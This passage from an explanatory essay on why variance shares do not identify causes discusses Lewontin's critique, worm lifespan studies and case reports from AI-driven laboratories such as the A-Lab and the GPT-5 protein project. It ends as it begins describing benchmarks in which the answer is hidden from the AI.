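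The *Scientific American* opinion piece *To Fix the Reproducibility Crisis, Rethink How We Do Experiments* similarly criticizes experiments that vary one factor at a time. The best temperature for growing cells, for example, may depend on the acidity or on how the cells were engineered. The piece recommends multifactorial designs, which the statistician Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s to improve crop growth. These designs vary several factors in planned combinations so that an analyst can estimate their separate and combined effects.

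The stirring and catalyst examples show four gaps between accounting for variation and explaining it:

- Unrecorded causes: a condition that nobody logged has no share of its own, so its effect appears under another input or as random error.
- Stand-in variables: an input such as "operator" or "Tuesday" can have a large share because it goes along with the condition that matters.
- Dependence on the range sampled: a powerful cause has a small share if it hardly varied in the recorded runs.
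- Interactions: an input may have little or no effect on average but a large one in combination with another input.

More runs of the same kind would estimate the shares more precisely but would not close any of these gaps.

### Lewontin's argument

Geneticists faced the same problem long before laboratories were automated. They often ask how much of the variation in a trait comes from genes, and answer with its heritability. *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research* defines broad heritability as the share of a trait's total variance that is attributed to genotype.

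Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued against the idea that heritability shows how far a change in environment could alter a trait. A trait can have a heritability of 1 in one population and still change completely when the environment changes. Lewontin points out that if this were not so, nobody could treat an inherited disorder of metabolism.

Part of Lewontin's argument concerns causes that work together. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one of them only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to split one person's height into inches from genes and inches from the environment. Scientists avoid this by analysing differences between people, but Lewontin argues that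 this replaces the original question with another.

The answer to the new question also depends on the population. A gene may account for little variance because it has little effect on the trait, or because nearly everyone in the population has the same version of it. ANOVA cannot distinguish these cases. The share of variance attributed to genes also depends on the mix of environments, and the share attributed to environment depends on the mix of genes, so ANOVA doesn't really separate the effects of genes and environment.

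With equal numbers of runs at each temperature, the catalyst's share of the variation was zero. If 90 per cent of the runs were at 60 °C, P would average 58 grams, Q would average 42, and the catalyst's share would be 51 per cent. The share would be the same if 90 per cent were at 40 °C, but Q would have the higher average.

Lewontin also argues that removing a source of variation does not necessarily reduce the total. Suppose both catalysts yield 50 grams at 50 °C. The temperature is 50 °C in 80 per cent of the laboratory's runs, but it drifts to 40 °C in 10 per cent and to 60 °C in another 10 per cent. The total variance is 45, of which 25 is random error. An engineer then installs a thermostat that holds every run at 60 °C. Temperature no longer varies, but the total variance rises to 125 because the catalysts differ much more at 60 °C than they did in most of the earlier runs.

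Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction instead, which is a table or graph that gives the trait for each combination of genotype and environment, as the small table of yields does for catalyst and temperature. Researchers can use it to predict the effect of changing the genotype or environment. They can also calculate the variance shares from it if they know how often each combination occurs, but they can't recover the norm of reaction from the shares.

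*Diversity and its causes* develops the objection through the choice of a standard mix of genotypes and environments. The standard could be an even mix, a mix that suits the researcher's interests, or the mix that history happened to produce. A laboratory calculating the share of variation due to temperature must likewise choose among the temperatures in its log, the full range of its incubators, and the range found in other laboratories.

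### What philosophers and biologists have replied

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, agrees with Lewontin and goes further, arguing that a variance share is a poor measure of a cause's strength even within the population that produced it. Northcott defines the strength of a cause as a difference between two outcomes:

strength = outcome with the cause as it is − outcome with a stated alternative, everything else being equal

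In Northcott's invented example, a farmer grows three breeds of plant with three fertilisers, in equal numbers. Average heights are 80, 50 and 20 units for the fertilisers but only 55, 50 and 45 for the breeds. Fertiliser accounts for 97 per cent of the variance and breed for 3 per cent, so fertiliser looks like the better investment. But that depends on which changes the farmer can afford:

| Possible change | Gain in average height |
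|---|---|
| Expensive fertiliser for half the plants | 7.5 |
| Expensive fertiliser for 40% of the plants | 3 |
| The best breed for two-thirds of the plants | 2.5 |
| The best breed for all the plants | 5 |

A farmer choosing between a small improvement in fertiliser and a complete change of breed should change the breed, even though breed accounts for a tiny share of the variance.

Lewontin saw no way to divide responsibility for one person's height, but Northcott thinks this makes sense once someone states what the case is being compared with. For a single plant of the best breed with expensive fertiliser, using that fertiliser instead of the average one added 30 units, and using that breed instead of the normal one added 5. Similarly, there is no single correct way to divide a failed laboratory run among its causes, but the laboratory can reasonably ask whether the run would have succeeded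 with a different batch and everything else the same.

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) explains why these disputes persist. Dividing up variation is algebra and requires no assumptions about causes. Those assumptions are needed only when someone interprets the terms as effects and chooses a what-if comparison, which specifies what stays fixed. Two scientists can therefore accept the same calculation but disagree about what it means because they have different comparisons in mind.

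Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the difference between statistical effects and measurable factors, which makes it look too easy to get from one to the other. The objection applies well to laboratories, where "operator" is a label but stirring speed can be measured. Lewontin's graphs have temperature on the horizontal axis, which presupposes that someone has already identified it as the factor to study. In the stirring example, nobody can draw the graph until someone takes the often harder step of suspecting the stirrer.

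Variance shares can show where to look for a cause, although they can't identify one. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* points out that knowing how cholesterol helps to block arteries does not reveal how much it contributes to differences in heart disease between people. That is a separate question, which requires data on how much people vary. The equivalent question in a laboratory is which inputs are associated with most of the current scatter in results.

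### Three worm laboratories and an unknown cause

The research programme that compared manual and automated worm assays has analysed its variation more thoroughly than most. In *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017) measured the lifespans of 22 strains in three US laboratories, with three trials of each strain per laboratory. In *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*, Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues (2025) analysed all the programme's published manual tests of chemicals, which covered about 231,000 worms.

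| Source of variation in lifespan | Untreated worms, 2017 | Tests of chemicals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Species and strain, including different responses to chemicals | 20% | 25% |
| Average differences between laboratories | 0% | 1% |
| Differences between laboratories specific to a species, strain or chemical | 7–8% | 1% |
| Trials, experimenters and plates within a laboratory | 15% | 15% |
| Individual worms and everything else | 57% | 59% |

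The near-zero average differences between laboratories don't mean that laboratory practice has no effect on lifespan. Lucanic and colleagues initially found extensive differences in the three laboratories' methods, which the laboratories then worked to remove. They bought agar from the same lots, used the same model of incubator and agreed on when to count a worm as dead. They also discovered that they had been recording the day of death in slightly different ways. "Laboratory" accounts for a small share of the variation because these practices no longer vary. Lucanic and colleagues did not test each practice separately, so the shares can't show which ones mattered.

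The genetic share of the variation depends heavily on the sample. It was about 20 per cent for the 22 untreated strains but about 44 per cent when Lucanic and colleagues tested chemicals on six of them. They had chosen the six to cover a wide range of lifespans, and many of the chemicals also widened the differences between strains.

The variation within each laboratory remains the main puzzle. Among untreated worms, the trial accounted for 9 per cent of the total variance, the plate for 6 per cent, and the experimenter for none. Repeating an assay a month later could change the result as much as switching to a different species. But "trial" covers everything that differed between one occasion and another, so the 9 per cent figure doesn't identify a cause.

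Some strains of the worm *C. briggsae* seemed to switch between two patterns of ageing. Across the three laboratories, 13 groups of the strain HK104 were short-lived and 12 were long-lived. Lucanic and colleagues say the evidence suggests that the cause is not the investigator, the site, the batch of plates or reagents, the overall temperature or humidity, or inherited effects of past food shortages. They suspect that the worms can enter different physiological states in response to some unknown cue.

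Driscoll and colleagues suggest other possible sources of variation between trials, including air pressure, brief exposure to light and temperature changes when someone opens an incubator. Some of the variation may be random. The cause could also act well before the measurements begin. *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* stresses that the environment shapes an organism throughout its development, so a log that covers only the assay might miss the period when the cause acted.

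Even without a cause, the shares are useful for planning experiments. A trial used at least 105 worms on three plates. If the total variance in individual lifespans is 100 units, the variance of one trial's average for a given strain is roughly

9 + 6/3 + 57/105 ≈ 11.5

Differences between trials account for only 9 per cent of the variance among individual worms but nearly 80 per cent of the variance in this average. Doubling the number of worms on each plate would lower the variance of the average only from 11.5 to 11.3, while averaging three separate trials would lower it to 3.8. Comparing treated with untreated worms in the same trial also cancels any trial effect that is equal in both groups. Driscoll and colleagues therefore recommend several repeats at different times.

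Researchers can also use the shares to decide what to investigate next. In the tests of chemicals, most of the variation within laboratories was between plates. Differences between plates made up 9.9 per cent of the total variation, compared with 2.2 per cent for trials. Lucanic and colleagues had already noticed this pattern and suggested that it might arise because researchers apply the chemical to each plate separately. Researchers could test this, for example, by mixing the chemical into one large batch of agar before pouring the plates.

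### Predicting failure from technicians and reagents

A more ambitious approach is to train a model on a laboratory's records and use it to identify the cause of each failure. Shuowei Li (2022) tried this in *Root Cause Analysis of Failure in Molecular Biology Workflows* at the University of Washington's BIOFAB, a laboratory that does biological work to order. BIOFAB uses software called Aquarium to log which technician performed each step and which reagents they used.

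Li's model represents each technician and reagent by a list of numbers. A technician's numbers reflect past successes and failures, and a reagent's reflect its age. Each also has a random code that lets the model learn about that technician or reagent individually. A neural network condenses this information, and a statistical model then estimates the probability that each step will succeed. The model treats a trial as successful only if every step succeeds, so it multiplies these probabilities.

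Li tested the model on real records of PCR, Gibson assembly (which joins pieces of DNA) and yeast strain construction. Li also simulated PCR and cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The table adds the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, assuming the test trials had the same success rate as the full set. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen successful trial a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

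| Data | Trials | Succeeded | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real PCR | 2,400 | 91% | 97.7% | 91% | 0.892 |
| Real Gibson assembly | 1,650 | 42% | 99.7% | 58% | 0.995 |
| Real yeast construction | 750 | 25% | 88.3% | 75% | 0.588 |
| Simulated PCR | 1,000 | 55% | 98.9% | 55% | 0.938 |
| Simulated protein synthesis, two kinds of fault | 6,000 | 12% | 86.8% | 88% | 0.924 |
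| Simulated protein synthesis, three kinds of fault | 6,000 | 20% | 75.1% | 80% | 0.819 |

Most of these accuracies measure how often the model correctly predicted whether a trial would succeed, but the dissertation's abstract presents them as the rate at which it "found the source of variability". Even the excellent result for Gibson assembly does not show why trials failed. If the laboratory gave its most difficult assemblies to one technician, that technician's name would predict failure even if their work was flawless. For yeast, the model ranked successes above failures only slightly more often than guessing would.

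Li could check the model's explanations only in the simulations, where the program had created the faults. In simulated protein synthesis with two kinds of fault, imprecise volumes transferred by technicians and degraded DNA templates, the model correctly identified the causes of failed trials in 92.8 per cent of cases. For PCR, the figure was 85.5 per cent. When Li added a third fault to the protein synthesis simulation, in which technicians sometimes picked up the wrong tube, the model's accuracy fell to 80.3 per cent. A wrong tube calls for a more careful technician and a degraded template for a fresh reagent, but Li concludes that the data alone can hardly distinguish the two faults, because a wrong tube contains none of the required template and a degraded one contains too little.

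Nobody knew the right answer for the real failures. Li gives an example in which the model ranks the steps of a failed yeast trial by their estimated probabilities of success. In the simulations, a low probability marks a step as suspect, but in the text about the yeast example, a high probability is the warning sign. Because the cause of the yeast failure is unknown, the example can't show whether either reading identifies the right step.

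Li also removed the trials of the technicians with the lowest scores and found that the success rate of the remaining Gibson assembly trials rose. This is weak evidence that retraining those technicians would help, because removing the people with the most failures raises the average whatever caused the failures, even if those people were given more than their share of difficult work. Li did not retrain anyone or replace any reagent in this test. Li notes that some automated biology laboratories test more directly by repeating a failed trial with a different chemical or technician.

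### What an explanation needs

Returning to operators A and B, suppose a chemist suspects the stirring speed. The chemist should first change the speed at random. Before each run, software picks 300 or 600 rpm, whoever the operator is. The speed then no longer goes along with the operator, the time of day or the reagent batch, except by chance. The possible explanations predict different average yields:

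| Operator and speed | If speed is the cause | If some other habit of the operator is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A at 300 rpm | 40 g | 40 g |
| A at 600 rpm | 60 g | 40 g |
| B at 300 rpm | 40 g | 60 g |
| B at 600 rpm | 60 g | 60 g |

The original log contains only the first and last rows, where the predictions agree. Randomly assigning operators to runs would correctly show that the choice of operator changes the yield, but it would not show why, because B would still stir at 600 rpm.

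Varying the operator and the speed together is not a problem here because the experiment includes all four combinations. If a laboratory changes several conditions at once without such a design, as happened in protein-production work with OpenAI's model GPT-5, nobody can tell which change produced any improvement.

A good explanation should also predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried. The formula predicts an average of 50 grams at 450 rpm for both operators. With 16 runs each, the standard error would be 5/√16, or 1.25 grams, so averages of 40 or 60 grams would clearly contradict that prediction. If both operators averaged 60 grams, speed could still be the cause, but yield would not rise steadily with speed. The chemist should record the prediction before the runs, because it is easy to find a formula that fits results already in the log.

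Finally, the proposed mechanism has to pass tests that could show it is wrong. Suppose the chemist thinks that faster stirring dissolves more of a gas that the reaction needs, but the stirrer might instead be raising the yield by warming the liquid. If a water bath holds the temperature steady and faster stirring still raises the yield by 20 grams, warming is not the reason. The gas explanation also predicts that higher gas pressure will raise the yield at 300 rpm, and that stirring faster will stop helping once the liquid can hold no more gas. The formula predicts 120 grams at 1,500 rpm. If the yield levels off well before that, the formula is wrong at high speeds, but the result is consistent with the gas explanation, and the chemist knows more about when the result will hold in other laboratories.

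The worm researchers ran a similar test on thioflavin T, whose benefit returned when they blocked blue light, but they have no comparable test for HK104's two lifespans. For compound X, suppose most of the logged variation in dimming is between batches, and a chemist blames an impurity. Removing the impurity from a strongly dimming batch should restore the light, and adding it to a clean batch should dim the wells. If neither happens, the chemist has the wrong explanation, even if batch accounts for 80 per cent of the variance.

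## Case reports from laboratories run with AI

Several laboratories that use AI to choose or interpret experiments have published detailed reports on single projects. These reports can't show how often such laboratories make mistakes, but when a report describes its controls and includes its data, readers can work out which faults rerunning the experiment would have revealed and which it would have repeated.

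### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab is an autonomous laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic materials. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new ones. Leeman, Liu and colleagues checked the claim compound by compound in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024).

The A-Lab's developers chose targets from the Materials Project, a database of known inorganic compounds and others computationally predicted to be stable. They picked compounds with no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which holds about 200,000 known structures. Software planned a recipe for each target. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. An algorithm then decided whether the synthesis had worked and, if not, adjusted the recipe.

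The laboratory reportedly made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days, and human intervention raised the number to 43. In 36 of the 43, the target made up more than half of the product by weight. The other seven were partial successes.

All these counts depend on how the software read the X-ray patterns. Atoms in a crystal repeat at regular distances, so a powder scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, the software starts from candidate crystal structures and calculates the pattern each would produce. It then adjusts details such as atomic spacing and the mixture's proportions until the calculated pattern fits the measured one, a method called Rietveld refinement. A good fit shows that the candidate could have produced the pattern, but another structure might have produced it too.

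Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 main successes. Some compounds had more than one:

| Error | Compounds (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known compound without that arrangement exists | 24 |
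| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common error concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal with two metals, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the metals share the same positions at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, probably because disorder takes a lot of computation to model. It can therefore list an ordered arrangement as a new compound when chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

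One of the A-Lab's products, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how to tell an ordered compound from a random mixture. If its magnesium and nickel atoms were ordered, its X-ray pattern would have an extra peak near 21 degrees, but it has none. The spacing of the atoms also fits a well-studied random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's product. That is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for a mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms.

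For another product, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the X-ray pattern can't show whether the compound is ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions give nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's data well with a known disordered compound and some tin oxide.

### Why another synthesis would not have helped

Making Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ ten more times would barely have helped to decide between the predicted structure and the known compound, because the two would produce almost the same peaks. The robots would have heated the same powders in the same way and probably got the same crystals and peaks, and the software would again have found that the predicted structure fitted them. A second laboratory using the same software and candidate structures would have agreed.

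Repeating the synthesis of Mg₃NiO₄ would have been equally uninformative, but a careful look at its first pattern was enough. Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ needs a measurement that responds to the arrangement of tin and antimony. Measuring which elements are present would help expose a mixture of compounds, but it could not distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one with the same formula.

Leeman and colleagues argue that the A-Lab's analysis should have included attempts to disprove its results as well as confirm them. Before announcing a new material, a chemist should test whether known materials explain the diffraction pattern, including unreacted starting powders and anything else that could form from the same ingredients. They conclude that none of the 43 materials was new when the A-Lab's paper appeared.

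The A-Lab's developers have since corrected their paper. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They also reread the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues counted. The corrected total leaves out the other four because X-ray diffraction alone could not show whether the targets were present. The developers also removed a compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, that they had included in the training data by mistake.

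In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the argument about novelty, but the argument about identification is harder to judge. Leeman and colleagues had no stake in the A-Lab, but they had to reconstruct its data from published graphs, and they do not claim their own fits are definitive. Szymanski and colleagues were defending their own work, though outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. Both groups could be right about many of the compounds if a disordered version of a target counts as the target. Neither group made the materials again, and doing so would not have helped for compounds like Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃.

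### A cheaper way to make protein

The measurements were less open to dispute in a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which has a robotic laboratory that customers can run remotely. The two companies used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it a well contains.

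In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report a cost of $422 per gram of protein. This is 40 per cent less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, tested in six rounds. Smith and colleagues give similar totals for the whole project, but say that GPT-5 designed 480 of the plates, with 29,527 different recipes. The figures they give for each round add up to slightly fewer, 28,008:

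| Round | Plates | Recipes | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no example recipes or results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients became available |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA template, better cell extract, internet access, a computer with analysis software, Olsen's paper, more data about each run |
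| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | New method of choosing which designs to run |

Each plate held 78 recipes, with four wells per recipe, along with positive and negative controls and purified protein of known concentration. At first, the spread among identical wells could exceed 40 per cent of their average. Staff then changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical spread fell to 17 per cent.

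With so many recipes, one can look impressive by luck alone. Suppose 1,000 recipes had the same true yield. If identical wells varied by 17 per cent, averages of four wells would vary by 8.5 per cent, and the best of the 1,000 averages would typically be more than 25 per cent too high. Simply rerunning the winning recipe is a good way to catch this, because the same luck is unlikely to recur. Smith and colleagues retested promising recipes in larger wells and, by hand, in small tubes. The $422 figure comes from four tubes.

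### What the 40 per cent is made of

The comparison with the earlier recipe is less reliable than the measurements of the new one, because the $698 figure uses the yield that Olsen's group published, not one measured in Ginkgo's laboratory. Yields depend heavily on conditions such as how much oxygen reaches the mixture. For example, GPT-5's cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the smallest wells.

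The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces:

- earlier recipe: $1,676 / 2.4 grams ≈ $698
- GPT-5's recipe: about $1,283 / 3.04 grams ≈ $422

The cost per litre fell by 23 per cent, and the higher yield accounted for the rest of the saving. If the earlier recipe had also yielded 3.04 grams in Ginkgo's tubes, it would have cost $551 per gram, and the saving would have been only 23 per cent. Rerunning the new recipe alone could not show whether the old one would have yielded that much. Someone would have to run the two side by side, with the same extract and DNA.

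Even the saving per litre may have little to do with GPT-5's choice of ingredients. Extract and DNA make up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the earlier recipe. Ginkgo's standard reaction used less of both, with 25 per cent extract instead of 30 and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7. Smith and colleagues also report that the cost of the other ingredients fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. If that figure applies to the cheapest recipe, extract and DNA account for about $330 of the $390 saved on each litre. GPT-5's choice of ingredients may have kept the yield high with less extract, but to test that, Ginkgo would have to run the earlier recipe with the same reduced amounts of extract and DNA.

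The results improved sharply in round 3, when several things changed together. Smith and colleagues credit the combination of software tools, DNA template, cell extract, extra data and Olsen's paper. OpenAI links the improvement to the computer, web browser and papers, and mentions separately that people had to improve the protocol. Repeating the round 3 recipes with the round 3 materials would show whether the gain is repeatable, but not what caused it.

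Ginkgo could separate some of the causes by running the best recipes from rounds 2 and 3 with both the old and the new materials. If the round 2 recipes did nearly as well as the round 3 recipes in the new extract with the new DNA, the materials would explain most of the gain. Measuring the value of the software tools would require having GPT-5 design recipes with and without them for the same extract.

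The data on individual ingredients have a similar weakness. In round 5, recipes with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without. The 95 per cent intervals are narrow (0.248–0.259 and 0.129–0.133), but GPT-5 chose which recipes contained spermidine and may have added it to mixtures that were better in other ways. Spermidine would then be a stand-in for whatever else raised the yield. The cheapest recipe contains no spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say that they need further experiments.

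The recipes may also work less well for other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one recipe on 12 other proteins. Six appeared in large enough amounts to see on a standard gel, and a second assay detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the cost result applies to one protein and one production system. All of the preprint's authors are current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded the work.

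### Controls that changed the conclusion

A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tested narrower claims about baker's yeast. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system searched about 60,000 recorded facts for patterns linking a strain's sensitivity to chemicals with the amounts of amino acids in its cells. The search produced 1,933 hypotheses, for example that yeast with less arginine resists caffeine better. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, designed the tests, and Eve grew the yeast. People checked the plans for safety and occasionally moved plates between machines.

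In a typical test, yeast grew for 20 hours with a harmful chemical, with an amino acid, with both, or with neither. Brunnsåker and colleagues then asked whether the two together changed growth by more or less than their separate effects would predict. They repeated the test with a second amino acid as a control, choosing one that their statistical model did not link to the hypothesis. Each condition had about ten cultures. (The paper gives ten as the maximum in one place and the minimum in another.)

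The paper gives the effect of each tested amino acid per millimolar of concentration. The table compounds these effects up to the dose of the control, so that the two are comparable:

| Amino acid and harmful chemical | Predicted effect on resistance | Effect of the tested amino acid on growth | Effect of the control on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | −65% | −32% (alanine) |
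| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | −38% | +46% (alanine) |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | +148% | +486% (alanine) |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | −36% | −37% (leucine) |
| Lysine, concentrated sucrose | Lower | +135% | +23% (valine) |

The prediction was wrong, but glutamine clearly made acetic acid more harmful to the yeast. Leucine, the control, did just as much damage, so the effect is not specific to glutamine. The yeast grew in a medium without amino acids, so adding almost any of them might change how the cells cope with acid. Without the control, the result would have looked like a discovery about glutamine, and repeating the glutamine cultures would probably have strengthened that narrower and less accurate conclusion.

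In the formic acid test, alanine protected the yeast much more than glutamate did and almost cancelled the effect of the acid. This also counts against the statistical model, which had found no role for alanine. (The paper's summary table seems to have the signs for this test the wrong way round, but the result contradicts the prediction either way.)

The system predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to concentrated sucrose, which draws water out of cells, but lysine protected the yeast. Valine, the control, protected it much less, so the effect seems fairly specific to lysine. The experiment refuted the hypothesis but suggested a new one to test, which a laboratory would have missed if it had recorded only whether each prediction passed.

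Arginine made caffeine more harmful, as predicted. Brunnsåker and colleagues consider the effect specific to arginine because alanine had a smaller effect, but alanine still reduced growth by about a third. Testing only alanine as a control can't show how much of arginine's effect other amino acids would share.

Brunnsåker and colleagues also measured whether each added substance accumulated in the cells, because every hypothesis assumed it would. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, but glutamate levels in the cells did not clearly rise. They suggest that the cells may convert it into another substance that causes the sensitivity. Of the nine hypotheses, three correctly predicted the effect on resistance and passed the test of specificity. Only the one about arginine and caffeine also correctly predicted accumulation in the cells.

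One of the three successes came from a second cycle. A model trained on data from the glutamate and formic acid test suggested that aminoadipate, a related substance, would protect yeast from formic acid, and the next experiment seemed to confirm it. But aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to the cells, and Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that the result may reflect saturation. For example, if the acid alone cuts growth to 20 per cent of normal and aminoadipate alone cuts it to 50 per cent, together they should cut it to 10 per cent. If the yeast always reaches 15 per cent before it stops growing, the combination will look like a partial rescue in every repeat. Lower doses of both would be a better test.

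Each hypothesis had its own plate, so its ten or so cultures used the same stock solutions and were run on the same day. These repeats are good protection against a badly filled well, but they would do little to reveal a mistake in preparing the plate.

### When every reaction fails

A good idea can also fail the same way each time a laboratory tests it. The risk is especially high for one-pot processes, in which several chemical steps take place in the same vessel, because an ingredient needed for one step may destroy an ingredient needed for another. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* announces a new one-pot process for joining carbon atoms to make the frameworks of possible drugs. The company says that its AI system Maria and Google's Gemini 4 conceived and validated the process in 31 days.

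Suppose a laboratory tests whether a one-pot synthesis works by running 300 reactions at different temperatures and concentrations, all with the same two incompatible ingredients. All 300 fail, but because they share this error, they provide little more evidence than a single well-run reaction that failed.

If the idea has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and a plan based on a right idea has a 25 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes every reaction fail, then 300 failed reactions under one plan can't lower the probability that the idea is right below about 14 per cent. If the laboratory divided the 300 reactions among four plans with independent faults, the chance that all four were faulty would be 0.4 per cent. Failures in all four could then lower the probability to about 0.3 per cent.

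The laboratory could look for the fault by mixing the ingredients two at a time and checking whether either disappears. It could also add a suspect ingredient to a reaction known to work. If that reaction stops, the ingredient is probably the problem, and the original idea is worth testing again with a substitute.

In the GPT-5 project, one mistake caused a whole plate of reactions to produce no protein. While designing the plate, GPT-5 converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, so the wells received glucose and ribose but none of the building blocks that the reaction needs to copy DNA into RNA. A full plate, with 78 recipes in four wells each, would contain 312 failed reactions with this same cause, and none of them would be evidence against the recipes GPT-5 had meant to test. Smith and colleagues found the mistake in the plate's design, where it was easy to see, but a log of volumes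 would not show an incompatibility between two ingredients.

Molecule.one has also worked with OpenAI on Chan-Lam coupling, a reaction that medicinal chemists depend on but struggle to run reliably. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 found an additive that improved yields for more than 80 per cent of the starting materials tested. The robots had worked with volumes of around a microlitre. According to Research & Development World, human chemists then repeated representative reactions by hand on a larger scale, including baseline runs without an oxidant. This is a stronger check than another robotic plate, because the scale, the equipment and the operator all changed. Such changes can greatly affect results, as when GPT-5's six best protein recipes yielded roughly 4 to 10 times as much in tubes as in the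 smallest wells.

### How far to trust case reports

Laboratories choose which projects to publish, and OpenAI, Ginkgo and Molecule.one have a commercial interest in the systems they describe. Outsiders rarely know how many similar projects failed. Suppose a company starts 20 projects based on wrong ideas, and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving a convincing result by luck. The chance of at least one such result is 64 per cent. Rerunning the experiments before publication would remove most of the lucky results, but it would not remove false results caused by a fault in the setup. The remaining false results would therefore be the ones most likely to repeat in further reruns.

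The people who built these systems also wrote most of the reports about them. The A-Lab is the exception, and it attracted the most damaging criticism partly because its developers had published their X-ray patterns, which outside chemists could reanalyze. The lack of corrections to the other systems' results doesn't show that those systems are more reliable. Neither the GPT-5 preprint nor the yeast paper reports that an outside laboratory repeated its experiments, although Brunnsåker and colleagues have released their data and code, so others can at least redo the analysis.

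The yeast paper is also less selective than most case reports, because it lists failed predictions as well as successful ones. Even so, its three successes out of nine are a poor guide to the other hypotheses. The system tried only five of the 16 amino acids for which it had hypotheses, and for each of the five it tested the hypothesis with the highest weight.

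## Tests in which the answer is known but hidden from the AI

Case reports can't give an error rate because nobody knows the correct answers. Researchers can get round this by testing an AI agent in a simulated world. They choose a law, simulate the data it would produce, and give the agent the data but not the law. They then compare the agent's conclusion with the law.

Because the answer is known, researchers can count errors that would go unnoticed in real discovery, such as a false law that predicts well or a true law that a verifier rejects. But Ding and colleagues point out that no benchmark can certify a new hypothesis when there is no matching paper, no dataset and no test that anyone can run yet. A hidden-answer test measures how often a method is right on problems like those in the test, not whether a particular new claim is true.

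Some tests use real papers instead of invented worlds. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. These errors are realistic, but the collection can include only those that somebody noticed. The designers of an invented world know every rule they put into it, although they can still overlook some of the consequences.

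### Familiar laws, slightly altered

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes Synthetic Universes, a set of pairs of simulated worlds. One world in each pair follows a familiar physical law and the other follows a close variant. In the familiar gravity world, for example, the force weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance divides the force by 4. In the altered one, the force weakens with the distance to the power 2.3, so doubling the distance divides the force by about 4.9.

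The agent, a version of Claude with programming tools, receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and reports an equation. If it merely recalls Newton's law, it will be right in the first world and wrong in the second. Chauhan scores each equation in two ways:

- **Prediction:** Software runs the equation forward and compares the result with a later part of the same motion and with a motion that starts differently. The typical error must stay within 10 per cent of a fixed scale.
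- **Mechanism:** A program checks whether the equation has the same form as the hidden law, for example an exponent close to 2.3.

In the 20 graded trials with altered laws, 8 equations predicted well and 5 matched the hidden law. Software could not interpret two of the answers. The other 18 divide as follows:

| | Right law | Wrong law |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted well | 2 | 6 |
| Predicted badly | 3 | 7 |

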